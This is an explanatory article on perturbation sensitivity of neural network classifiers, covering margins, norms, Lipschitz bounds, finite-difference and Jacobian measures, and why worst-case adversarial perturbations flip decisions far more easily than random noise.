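# Perturbation sensitivity of neural networks: how it is measured, how it relates to adversarial examples, and what penalising it achieves

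## Output change, decision change and the margin between them

Perturbation sensitivity is how much a neural network's output changes when its input changes slightly. For an image classifier, a perturbation is a small change to the pixel values, caused by sensor noise, lossy compression or a person trying to make the classifier fail. Researchers estimate sensitivity from the network's outputs at nearby inputs or from its derivatives, and many treat low sensitivity as a sign of robustness. Several training methods are designed to reduce sensitivity.

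Sensitivity describes how much a classifier's outputs change, but people act on its decision, which is only loosely related to the size of that change. The outputs can change a lot without changing the decision, and a small change can alter the decision if the two highest class scores were already close.

### Scores, decisions and margins

A classifier for C classes computes C scores from each input, one per class. Machine-learning papers often call these scores logits. The class with the highest score is the decision. Most networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but the conversion keeps their order, so it does not change the decision. The margin is the difference between the highest score and the second highest.

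Suppose a network gives a photograph scores of 7.1 for "cat", 6.8 for "fox" and 1.0 for "lorry". The decision is "cat" and the margin is 0.3. A perturbation that raises all three scores by 2 changes the output considerably but leaves the decision and the margin the same. Another perturbation that lowers "cat" by 0.2 and raises "fox" by 0.2 changes the output far less, but it changes the decision to "fox".

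With two classes, the decision depends on a single number s(x), the score of the first class minus the score of the second for an input x. The decision is the first class when s(x) is positive and the second when it is negative. The margin is |s(x)|, and the inputs where s(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. In ordinary networks s changes continuously with the input, but the decision jumps at the boundary. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that, because of this jump, only a constant classifier can obey a limit on how much its decision changes per unit of input change. For any other classifier, such a limit has to apply to the scores.

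### The size of a perturbation

To call a perturbation small, one has to choose a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. Write δ for the perturbation and δ₁, …, δ_d for its entries, one for each of the d input coordinates. Three norms matter here:

- the l2 norm, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), which is ordinary straight-line distance;
- the l∞ norm, the largest |δᵢ|;
- the l1 norm, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|.

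Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in l∞ and 2.8 in l2. Changing one pixel by 0.9 gives a perturbation of size 0.9 in both norms, so the single-pixel change is nine times as large in l∞ but about a third as large in l2.

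The case for l∞ rests on how computers store images. Files often keep 8 bits per pixel and discard everything finer than 1/255 of the full range. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a classifier therefore has no good reason to treat two images differently if they differ by less than this amount in every pixel. Neither l∞ nor l2 models human vision, and two perturbations of equal norm can look very different to a person.

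Sensitivity is the output change divided by the size of the input change that caused it. For a two-class score s, this is |s(x+δ) − s(x)| / ‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the input change δ in the chosen norm. The value depends on the norm, so it means little unless the norm is stated. It also depends on the direction of δ, since a network's score may barely change when an image gets brighter but change a lot when a faint texture is added. Worst-case sensitivity is the largest value over all directions at a given input.

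### Slopes and dual norms

For very small perturbations, derivatives describe how the output changes. The input gradient of s at x, written ∇s(x), lists the derivative of the score s with respect to each input coordinate, which is how fast the score rises as that one pixel brightens. A network with several outputs has one gradient per output, and the matrix with these gradients as its rows is called the Jacobian. For a ten-class digit classifier it has 10 rows and 784 columns. The change in the gap between two classes' scores depends on the difference between their rows, because a direction that raises both scores equally leaves the gap unchanged. Many methods differentiate the loss instead of a score. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

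If g is the gradient of the score, a perturbation δ changes the score, to first order, by g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d. How large can this sum be if ‖δ‖ is at most ε?

When the l2 norm of δ is limited to ε, the change is largest if δ points along the gradient g, and it equals ε times the l2 norm of g. When the l∞ norm is limited to ε instead, each pixel can move by up to ε independently. The change is then largest if every pixel moves by the full ε, upward where the derivative is positive and downward where it is negative. It equals ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), which is ε times the l1 norm of g. In both cases, the norm applied to the gradient is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The l2 norm is its own dual, and l1 is the dual of l∞. In general, lp is the dual of lq when 1/p + 1/q = 1.

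For a two-pixel input with gradient (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the best l2 perturbation is (0.06, −0.08), which raises the score by 0.5. The best l∞ perturbation is (0.1, −0.1), which raises it by 0.7.

On real images the l1 norm is much larger, because hundreds or thousands of tiny slopes add up. Goodfellow and his co-authors showed that an l∞ perturbation of size ε can shift a linear score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. If m stays fixed, the shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) showed that the shift instead grows like √n, because standard initialisation gives units with more inputs smaller weights, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They proved this for a wide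 class of networks before training, and found a similar dependence on input size in experiments after training.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, by deliberate search, so that the model errs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a numerical optimiser to look for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, misclassified 1.64% of MNIST test images. Perturbations with an average root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. This size corresponds to an l2 distance of about 1.6, which is less than the distance produced by changing every pixel by 0.1.

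These networks are old and tiny, but the phenomenon also occurs in later ones. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is part of continuing theoretical work on how general it is, and covers convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the years after the discovery.

### Moving, flipping and being wrong

In an adversarial example, the network's score changes, its decision changes, and the new decision is wrong. Much confusion about robustness comes from treating these as one event.

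As the cat-and-fox example shows, a change in a network's scores is different from a change in its predicted class. A change in class is also different from an error. Simon-Gabriel and co-authors define a classifier's adversarial vulnerability as the probability that some perturbation of the permitted size changes its predicted class, and they distinguish this from the drop in accuracy under attack. A change from one wrong class to another counts towards vulnerability but does not reduce accuracy, because the answer was already wrong.

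The reverse case, a decision that never flips and is nevertheless wrong, matters more for anyone who wants to read low sensitivity as quality. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, count a robust error whenever some perturbation within the budget ε, including no perturbation at all, leaves the classifier wrong. They split the total exactly:

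robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two. In one illustration, inputs are spread evenly on a line from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error of 0, but every input lies within ε of the edge of a stripe, so its boundary error and robust error are both 1. A classifier that labels every input positive has a boundary error of 0 and a natural error of one half, so its robust error is one half. This second classifier has zero sensitivity and the lower robust error, although it has learned nothing about the labels.

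The stripes are contrived because the true label changes within the perturbation budget, whereas people assume that an imperceptible change to a photograph leaves its label the same. The arithmetic still holds generally, so making a classifier less responsive can remove boundary error but cannot, by itself, remove natural error. Brau and co-authors give the same warning about formal proofs of robustness, because if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the proof establishes that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

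Decision stability means that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the predicted class. The stability radius of an input is its distance to the nearest input that the classifier assigns to a different class. Neither depends on the correct label, whereas robust accuracy counts only inputs that the classifier labels correctly and continues to label correctly under perturbation.

### Margin divided by sensitivity

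Output change and decision change are linked by a short piece of arithmetic. Take a two-class score s and suppose that it changes by at most L per unit of input change:

|s(x+δ) − s(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖.

For the decision to flip, the score has to travel from s(x) to zero or beyond, a change of at least |s(x)|. A perturbation that flips the decision therefore satisfies |s(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖, or

‖δ‖ ≥ |s(x)| / L.

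No perturbation smaller than |s(x)|/L can change the decision. This holds in any norm, as long as L is the Lipschitz constant for that norm. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) states the result for L = 1, where the guaranteed radius is the size of the score. With more than two classes, the gap between the top two scores replaces |s(x)|, with a constant that depends on the norm.

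A less sensitive model can have a less stable decision if its score is closer to zero. For some input, model A has a score of 10 and L = 5, so its decision cannot flip within a distance of 10/5 = 2. Model B has a score of 0.5 and L = 1, so its decision is guaranteed only within a distance of 0.5. Model B is five times less sensitive, but its guaranteed radius is a quarter as large. If both scores are linear, with slopes of exactly 5 and 1 in their steepest directions, these radii are the true distances to the boundary. A perturbation of size 1 in the worst direction then lowers model A's score from 10 to 5, which leaves its decision unchanged, but lowers model B's score from 0.5 to −0.5, which flips its decision.

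Sensitivity alone is almost arbitrary, because rescaling a model's scores changes its sensitivity but not its decisions. Dividing model A's score by 5 everywhere gives a score of 2 with L = 1, and dividing it by 1,000 gives 0.01 with L = 0.005. The radius is 2 in both cases because no input has changed class. Béthune and co-authors use this observation to answer the complaint that networks with a low limit on sensitivity must be weak classifiers. Dividing the scores of any network with a finite L by L gives a network with L = 1 and the same decisions, accuracy and adversarial examples. The same researchers also trained a network held to L = 1 until it reproduced 99.96% of randomly assigned labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A limit on the slope of the score therefore does not seem to restrict how intricate the decision boundary can be.

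The ratio |s|/L is a lower bound on the true stability radius, and it is exact only when the score falls at the full rate L all the way to the nearest point of the boundary. If the score falls more slowly, the true radius is larger than |s|/L, perhaps much larger. Overestimating the radius is more dangerous, and this can happen when L is too small. The smallest L that holds for every pair of inputs is the Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable score and l2 perturbations, it equals the largest gradient norm anywhere in the input space, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) set out in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The gradient norm at x may be too small to use as L, because the score may steepen a short distance away.

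Szegedy and co-authors computed upper bounds of this kind for each layer of an image classifier. They correctly cautioned that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, and added that a small bound guarantees that there are none. That guarantee also depends on the margin because, as model B shows, a bound of 1 is small or large only relative to the margin.

### From better generalisation to defence

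Researchers were trying to make networks less sensitive more than twenty years before the phrase "adversarial example" appeared. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) wanted a network trained on one set of characters to do well on another. They proposed double backpropagation, which adds a penalty on the network's derivatives to the usual training objective. They argued, there and in a journal paper the following year, that small changes to an input should not change the output. The aim was fewer mistakes on ordinary test data, with no attacker in mind.

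According to Brau and co-authors, one of whom is Battista Biggio, the systematic study of worst-case perturbations began when Biggio and other security researchers showed that an adversary could evade classifiers at test time, and Szegedy's group independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers. When Szegedy and co-authors suggested penalising their layer-by-layer bounds, the benefit they mentioned was still better generalisation, the motive in earlier work.

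Within a year, Gu and Rigazio (2014) had used the penalty as a defence. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they penalised the Jacobian of each layer and then attacked the resulting networks. For a small MNIST network, the average distortion in a successful attack rose by about a quarter, from 0.084 to 0.107, while the error on clean test images rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. The penalty had moved the decision boundary somewhat further from the data, but the attacks still succeeded on every image.

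Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, returned to double backpropagation, which they called "a very old idea", and tested it against several attacks. Two years later, Simon-Gabriel and co-authors arrived at the same kind of penalty by asking how much a small l2 attack raises the loss. They found that, to first order, the rise is proportional to the l2 norm of the loss gradient, and noted that training against this rise leads back to Drucker and Le Cun's method. The penalty derived this way limits the rise in loss, but on an input with a wide margin the loss can rise a good deal before the decision changes.

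## Measuring sensitivity with finite differences

The simplest way to estimate how steeply a network's output changes with its input is to run the network on two nearby inputs, subtract one output from the other and divide by the distance between the inputs. The result, called a finite difference, doesn't require access to the network's weights, so the method works even on a model that users can only query.

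### A single probe

A probe has five steps:

1. Choose an input x, such as a test image.
2. Choose a direction v with length 1 in the chosen norm. It can be a single pixel, a random pattern or the direction towards another image.
3. Choose a step h, the distance to move along v.
4. Choose an output f, which can be a class score, the difference between two scores, a probability or the loss.
5. Run the network on x and on x + hv, subtract the outputs and divide by h.

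This gives the forward difference:

(f(x + hv) − f(x)) / h.

The central difference steps the same distance both ways:

(f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h.

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook by Mathieu Blondel and Vincent Roulet, compares these formulas on the function log(1 + eᵗ) at t = 1. This function is the usual training loss for a two-class network when the wrong class's score exceeds the right one's by t. Its true slope at t = 1 is 0.7311. With h = 0.1, the forward difference gives 0.7407 and the central difference gives 0.7309, so the central difference's error is about 65 times smaller.

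The absolute value of a forward difference is exactly the sensitivity to the perturbation hv, so 0.7407 is the correct sensitivity to a perturbation of size 0.1. It is inaccurate only as an estimate of the derivative, which is the slope for an infinitely small step.

### The best step size

Write f′, f″ and f‴ for the first three derivatives of the output along v. Taylor's formula gives

f(x + hv) = f(x) + hf′ + h²f″/2 + h³f‴/6 + …

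The forward difference (f(x + h) − f(x))/h differs from f′(x) by about h|f″(x)|/2, which is called truncation error. In the central difference (f(x + h) − f(x − h))/(2h), the f″ terms cancel, so the error is about h²|f‴(x)|/6. Both errors shrink with h, which is a reason to make h small.

Rounding prevents this. A computer stores each output with a relative error of up to u, the unit round-off of its number format. Each of the two outputs can be off by u|f|, so their difference can be off by 2u|f|, and dividing by a small h magnifies the error. As *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey by Baydin and colleagues, explains, rounding error becomes dominant as h decreases. The total error of the forward difference is about

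h|f″|/2 + 2u|f|/h.

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to h is zero, that is, where |f″|/2 = 2u|f|/h². The best step is therefore

h = 2√(u|f| / |f″|).

At this step size the two errors are equal, and their sum is 2√(u|f||f″|). Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, derive the same rule for functions with any bounded error, with the error bound replacing u|f|. Their general formula also covers the central difference, for which the best step size is the cube root of 3u|f|/|f‴|.

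The table gives the best step sizes and the resulting errors when |f|, |f″| and |f‴| all equal 1. It compares ordinary 32-bit arithmetic with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many neural networks use.

| Format | u | Best forward step | Forward error | Best central step | Central error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.00000006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.00002 |
| bfloat16 | 0.004 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

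Many robustness tests allow each pixel to change by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. The best step size for a forward difference in bfloat16 is about four times that. With h = 8/255, the rounding error can be 0.25, which is enough to hide a slope of 0.2.

Rounding affects the inputs too. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so adding 0.001 to a pixel near 0.8 leaves the stored value unchanged. The two runs then have identical inputs, so the probe gives a sensitivity of exactly zero for any network. Running the probe in 32-bit arithmetic avoids most of this problem. Even then, u|f| is an optimistic estimate of the error in f, because every layer rounds its own results.

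The formula for the best step also contains f″, which nobody knows in advance. Shi and colleagues get round this with a search. For a trial step h, they compute

|f(x + 4hv) − 4f(x + hv) + 3f(x)| / 8ε,

where ε is the largest error expected in one output. The weights 1, −4 and 3 cancel both the value and the slope of f, leaving 6h²f″ plus noise. A ratio below 1.5 means that noise dominates and h is too small, while a ratio above 6 means that h is too large. The search multiplies or divides h by 4 until it has bracketed a suitable value, then bisects. Apart from higher-order terms, it ends at between about 0.4 and 1.5 times the best step.

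### Kinks in ReLU networks

Taylor's formula assumes a smooth function, but many networks are not smooth because their units apply the ReLU function, max(0, z). This function has slope 0 for negative z, slope 1 for positive z and a kink at zero. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, describe the scores of such a network as piecewise linear in the input, meaning that the input space divides into regions and every score is a linear function plus a constant within each region.

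Inside one region f″ is zero, so a finite difference of a score has no truncation error, and a larger step only reduces the rounding error. If the step crosses into another region, the forward difference becomes an average of the slopes along the way, weighted by the distance travelled in each region. Suppose the slope changes from m₁ to m₂ at a distance a from x, with a < h. The forward difference is then

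m₁ + (m₂ − m₁)(h − a)/h.

A single ReLU unit at z = −0.01 has a true slope of 0. The forward difference gives 0 with a step of h = 0.005, but 0.67 with h = 0.03. The central difference with h = 0.03 gives 0.33, which is half the error, but it uses points on both sides of z and so can cross a kink in either direction. Exactly at the kink, the forward difference is 1 and the central difference is 0.5 for any step size. Near a kink, the central difference therefore largely loses the advantage it has on smooth functions.

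How often a probe crosses a kink depends on where it starts. Novak and colleagues coded each ReLU unit as 1 if it was active and 0 if it was not, so the combined codes identified the linear region containing the input. They moved along closed paths through input space and counted how often the codes changed. In a network trained on MNIST, changes were much rarer near training images than elsewhere. A step of the same size may therefore stay within one region near a real digit but cross several near an image of random pixels.

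A simple check is to repeat the probe with half the step. If the two estimates differ by more than rounding error can explain, the output curves or has a kink within the step, so no single slope describes it there.

### Combining many probes

A finite-difference probe measures a network's sensitivity along one input direction. If the network has C outputs and d input coordinates, a small step of size h along a direction v changes the outputs by approximately hJv, where J is the C × d Jacobian. Dividing the change in all the outputs by h therefore estimates the vector Jv. There are two common ways to summarise these estimates over many directions.

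The first is to average over random directions. Let v be a unit vector in the l2 norm, drawn uniformly from all directions. Its squared entries add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each has an average of 1/d. The product of two different entries averages zero, because either entry is equally likely to be positive or negative. When ‖Jv‖² is expanded, only the squared entries of J survive:

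average of ‖Jv‖² = (sum of all Jᵢⱼ²) / d = ‖J‖_F² / d.

Here ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm of J, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Novak and colleagues derive the equivalent result for Gaussian noise. If each pixel receives independent noise with a small variance, the mean squared change in the output is that variance times ‖J‖_F².

Averaging the squared lengths of the probes and multiplying by d gives an estimate of ‖J‖_F². For a single score and n probes, the relative standard error is about √(2/n), so 200 probes give an accuracy of about 10%. Squaring makes all rounding errors positive, so they push the estimate upwards instead of averaging out. They matter more in random directions than in the steepest direction because the slopes are smaller. For example, a score whose gradient has an l2 norm of 5 on a 784-pixel image has a steepest slope of 5, but its typical slope in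 a random direction is 5/√784, or about 0.18.

The other summary is the largest singular value of J, which is the greatest length that Jv can have for any unit vector v. It gives the worst-case l2 sensitivity for very small perturbations. Power iteration finds it without building the whole matrix:

1. Start with a random unit vector v.
2. Compute u = Jv.
3. Compute w = Jᵀu, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged.
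4. Divide w by its length to get the new v, and return to step 2.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so v gradually turns toward the direction with the largest value. If the two largest values are 3 and 2, each round multiplies the ratio of the second part to the first by 4/9. After five rounds, the ratio is less than 2% of its starting value. Stopping early can only underestimate the largest singular value, because that value is the maximum length of Jv over all unit vectors v.

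A forward difference can approximate Jv, but approximating Jᵀu would require a separate probe for every pixel, so in practice power iteration relies on automatic differentiation. Power iteration is unnecessary for a network with a single output, because J is then the gradient and its largest singular value is the gradient's length. With C outputs, the largest singular value lies between ‖J‖_F/√C and ‖J‖_F. The average of ‖Jv‖² over random unit directions v, multiplied by d, equals ‖J‖_F², so for ten classes the square root of this product is within a factor of about 3.2 of the worst local slope.

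### The cost compared with automatic differentiation

Automatic differentiation computes derivatives by applying the chain rule to every operation in a program. It has no step size or truncation error, and deep-learning software uses it to train networks. Forward mode carries a direction v through the network to produce Jv. Reverse mode runs the network, then works backwards from a weighting u of the outputs to produce Jᵀu. According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, either product takes roughly twice as much computation as running the function once.

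A finite-difference probe in a single direction also takes two runs, so it saves no computation compared with forward mode. It is impractical for a full gradient, which for d inputs takes d + 1 runs with the forward formula and 2d with the central formula. That is 785 or 1,568 runs for an MNIST digit, and a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels needs 150,529 even with the forward formula. Reverse mode computes the gradient of one output with about as much computation as two runs, whatever the number of pixels, but it needs more memory because it must store the intermediate results of every layer for the backward pass.

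*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* concludes that finite differences are suited to black-box functions with few inputs and to checking that a gradient is coded correctly. They are also useful for measuring sensitivity when a system contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixels to 8 bits, or when we want the effect of a perturbation of a definite size, which a derivative does not give. In a training loss, they can replace a derivative to avoid differentiating twice.

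When an average over noise is enough, measuring it can be much faster than computing the Jacobian. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, timed both on four convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Measuring the response to random noise took 0.085 seconds, against 1.165 seconds for the Jacobian. But the noise measure summarises the response in one number, while the Jacobian contains the slope of every output in every direction.

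### Scores, probabilities or the loss

The same network can look steep or flat depending on which output the probe uses. Softmax is usually used to turn scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes and a score difference s, the probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its slope with respect to s is p(1 − p).

At s = 0 this slope is 0.25. At s = 10 it is about 0.000045, so the same small change in s changes the probability about 5,500 times less. In bfloat16 the probability at s = 10 rounds to exactly 1 and still does after a modest step, so the finite-difference estimate is zero.

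A flat probability often means that the decision is far from changing, since s = 10 is a wide margin if the score's slope is moderate. The change in probability therefore depends on both slope and margin, and a small change could come from a shallow slope or a wide margin. It is equally small when the network is confidently wrong. The loss, by contrast, is log(1 + e⁻ˢ) if the first class is correct, and its slope with respect to s has size 1 − p. This is almost zero for a confident correct answer and almost 1 for a confident error, but computing it requires the correct label.

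Researchers disagree about whether sensitivity is more informative when measured on a network's scores or on its probabilities. Novak and colleagues used the Jacobian of the probabilities, and reported in a footnote that the Jacobian of the scores predicted test performance less well. Forouzesh and colleagues found the opposite. Their noise measure had a correlation of 0.648 with test loss when computed from the scores, and 0.381 from the probabilities. For the Jacobian norm, the correlations were 0.414 and 0.116. They attribute the difference to confident errors, where softmax makes the network look insensitive.

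The first group studied fully connected networks and the second studied convolutional ones, so the results need not conflict. Using test loss may also favour scores. Forouzesh and colleagues note that dividing a classifier's scores by a constant lowers both the test loss and the sensitivity. Some of the correlation could therefore arise because both depend on the scale of the scores.

Their measure also averages the changes in all the scores before taking the variance. As a result, in the cat-and-fox example, the harmless rise of 2 in every score counts in full, but the small change that flips the decision does not count at all. For studying decisions, it is better to measure changes in the difference between the two highest scores.

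### Relative measures

Slopes also depend on the units of the input. Rescaling pixels from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 0 to 255, and adjusting the first layer to match, makes every slope 255 times smaller without changing the network's decisions. Shu and Zhu (2019) criticise the Jacobian norm for this dependence in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*.

One remedy is to compare relative changes. Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, use the ratio

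κ = (‖δy‖ / ‖y‖) / (‖δx‖ / ‖x‖),

where x and y are the input and the scores, and δx and δy are their changes. If a 1% change in an image changes the scores by 5%, κ is 5. The model for this ratio is the condition number of numerical analysis. A condition number of 10ᵏ means that a calculation can lose up to k digits of accuracy.

For a two-class score s with a maximum slope of L, the largest κ is L‖x‖/|s|. Dividing ‖x‖ by this κ gives |s|/L, the guaranteed radius from the margin argument. The relative measure therefore accounts for the margin, unlike the absolute slope. This does not hold with more classes, because ‖y‖ is then the norm of the whole score vector, not the gap between the top two scores.

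Maheshwari and colleagues calculated κ for 16,500 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, on two older convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-19. They made the perturbations with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear to find a small change that flips its decision. The average κ was about 102 for AlexNet and 117 for VGG-19, with maxima of 651 and 825. Random perturbations of the same sizes gave averages of under 2 for AlexNet and about 3 for VGG-19. The true maxima could be higher, because DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips a decision rather than the change with the largest κ.

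The researchers wanted to know how coarsely a chip could store the inputs. They rounded log₂ κ up and added one, which gave 8 bits for the average κ and 11 for the largest. This is probably too cautious for ordinary rounding, since there is no reason to expect rounding errors to align with an adversarial perturbation. The researchers acknowledge that fewer than 11 bits may be enough where occasional misclassifications do little harm.

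Dividing by ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ removes the units, but κ still depends on the choice of zero point. Adding 100 to every score makes κ much smaller without affecting any decision, and subtracting the average image from every input, a common preparation step, also changes κ. Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, avoids this by measuring the noise against the spread of the signal across a data set. His normalised sensitivity is the noise-to-signal ratio at the output divided by the same ratio at the input. Both ratios are calculated from standard deviations, which don't change when a constant is added. A value above 1 means that the network amplifies noise relative to the signal. However, the measure describes a network's sensitivity over a whole data set, not its sensitivity at a particular image.

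Shu and Zhu measure the size of a perturbation by how far it shifts the network's predicted probabilities. Their measure stays the same under any smooth change of input units, which lets them compare perturbations of pixels with perturbations of weights. But this also means the measure doesn't account for pixel distance. If two networks make the same predictions on an image, but one network's predictions change ten times as fast in every pixel direction, the measure gives both the same value, even though a perturbation a tenth the size has the same effect on the faster-changing one.

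### A probabilistic bound on error

All the measures above describe changes in the output. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, instead track how noise affects a network's error, treating the network as a black box. They add Gaussian noise to the numeric inputs of a whole data set, scaled to each feature's own standard deviation, and compute the mean squared error against the correct answers. Their measure is the smallest θ for which

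P(mean squared error ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, θ is an error bound that holds in at least 95% of noise draws. Repeated random sampling gives an estimate of θ at each noise level σ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. For classifiers, the Brier score replaces the squared error. It is half the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The robustness curve plots θ, divided by the error without noise, against σ.

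This was tried on small networks for five data sets. On MNIST, θ reached twice the noise-free error at σ = 0.15 with noise on every pixel, and at σ = 0.46 with noise on a random quarter of the pixels. For a breast-cancer classifier with noise on every feature, θ reached twice the noise-free error at σ = 0.30. A heart-disease classifier never reached twice its noise-free error, even at σ = 1.

These ratios make networks that were inaccurate to begin with look less sensitive. Without noise, the MNIST network had a Brier score of 0.014 and the heart-disease network 0.106, so even after the MNIST network's error doubled, it was about a quarter of the heart-disease network's noise-free error. Levene and Harris also rank the data sets with an index that compares the shapes of the curves but ignores their heights. A network for predicting cancer death rates ranks first on this index, although its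 error doubled at σ = 0.055, the smallest σ for any of the networks.

The bound on θ also applies only to the average over a data set, so errors on individual inputs can be large, and it covers only noise drawn from the chosen distribution. Levene and Harris define a second quantity that needs no labels, the mean squared difference between a network's outputs with and without noise. For small σ and noise of equal variance on every input, this is σ² times the average squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which random finite differences also estimate.

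## Random perturbations, worst-case perturbations and adversarial examples

A deliberate perturbation can change a network's decision even when random noise of the same size barely changes its output. Random noise measures the output's slope in a typical direction, while an adversarial attack is designed to find the direction with the steepest slope. For an input with thousands of coordinates, these two slopes can differ by a factor of a hundred.

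### A linear example

Suppose a linear two-class classifier computes its score from 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. An image has a score of 1, which puts it in the first class, and an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.0314.

The worst perturbation lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314, so 10,000 of them lower it by 3.14. The score falls from 1 to −2.14 and the decision flips. A change of 0.01 per pixel, about a third as large, would have brought the score to zero.

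If every pixel instead changes by the same 8/255 but an independent coin toss decides each sign, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n independent terms of size a with random signs has a standard deviation of a√n, which here is 0.000314 × 100 = 0.031, so the score usually stays between about 0.94 and 1.06. Flipping the decision would require the score to fall by 1, or 32 standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, puts the probability of this below 10⁻²²⁰, so no feasible number of noise trials would produce a flip.

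The attacker doesn't need to get every sign right, because the decision flips once 6,594 of the 10,000 pixels move in the harmful direction. Choosing the signs at random moves about 5,000 pixels in that direction, with a standard deviation of about 50, so a random perturbation almost never flips the decision.

The same gap appears in l2 distance. The weight vector has an l2 norm of 1, so the decision boundary is 1 away from the image. Both perturbations have an l2 norm of 3.14, more than three times that distance. The random one does not cross the boundary because it runs almost parallel to it. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√d. Here that is 1/100, so a random step of length 3.14 moves the image only about 0.031 towards or away from the boundary.

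### The square root of the dimension

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a general version of this result for linear two-class classifiers. They compared an input's distance to the boundary with its noise radius, the radius of the largest sphere around the input on which at most a fraction r of the points get a different decision. For r below 1/12, the noise radius divided by the boundary distance lies between

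√d / √(2 ln(2/r)) and √d / √(1 − 12r).

If r is 1%, these limits are 0.31√d and 1.07√d. For an input with d = 10,000 dimensions, the noise radius is therefore 31 to 107 times the distance to the boundary. A normal approximation gives 43 times.

They also measured both distances for a linear support vector machine that distinguished handwritten 4s from 5s in MNIST, with every image scaled to an l2 norm of 1. The average boundary distance was 0.08 and the average noise radius was 0.97, so the noise had to be almost as large as the image for 1% of draws to change the decision. The ratio of 12 matches the normal approximation's prediction for 784 pixels. Two nonlinear versions of the classifier had ratios of 11 and 10.

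The theorem fixes the ratio of the two distances but not their sizes. If the boundary were at a distance of 5 from every digit, noise would still be far less effective than an attack, but the attack would have to change the image beyond recognition. Explaining fragility therefore also requires explaining why the boundary is so close.

The 2015 paper attributes adversarial examples to classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. In its example, images of one class contain a vertical line and images of the other a horizontal line, and every pixel is also very slightly brighter in the first class. A linear classifier can label every image correctly by adding up the pixels' brightness, but a faint change in brightness flips its decision. A quadratic classifier can detect the line's orientation, which takes a much larger perturbation to change. On the MNIST task, more flexible classifiers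 also had boundaries up to four times further from the images. But inflexibility can't be the whole explanation, because deep networks are flexible enough to memorise random labels and still have adversarial examples.

### Partly random perturbations and curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied perturbations between random noise and worst-case attacks. In their semi-random setting, an attacker searches for the smallest perturbation that flips the decision, but only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. For a linear classifier with any number of classes, this perturbation is, with high probability, about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest unrestricted one, because projecting the weight vector onto a random subspace keeps about m/d of its squared length. The steepest slope within the subspace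 is therefore about √(m/d) times the full slope.

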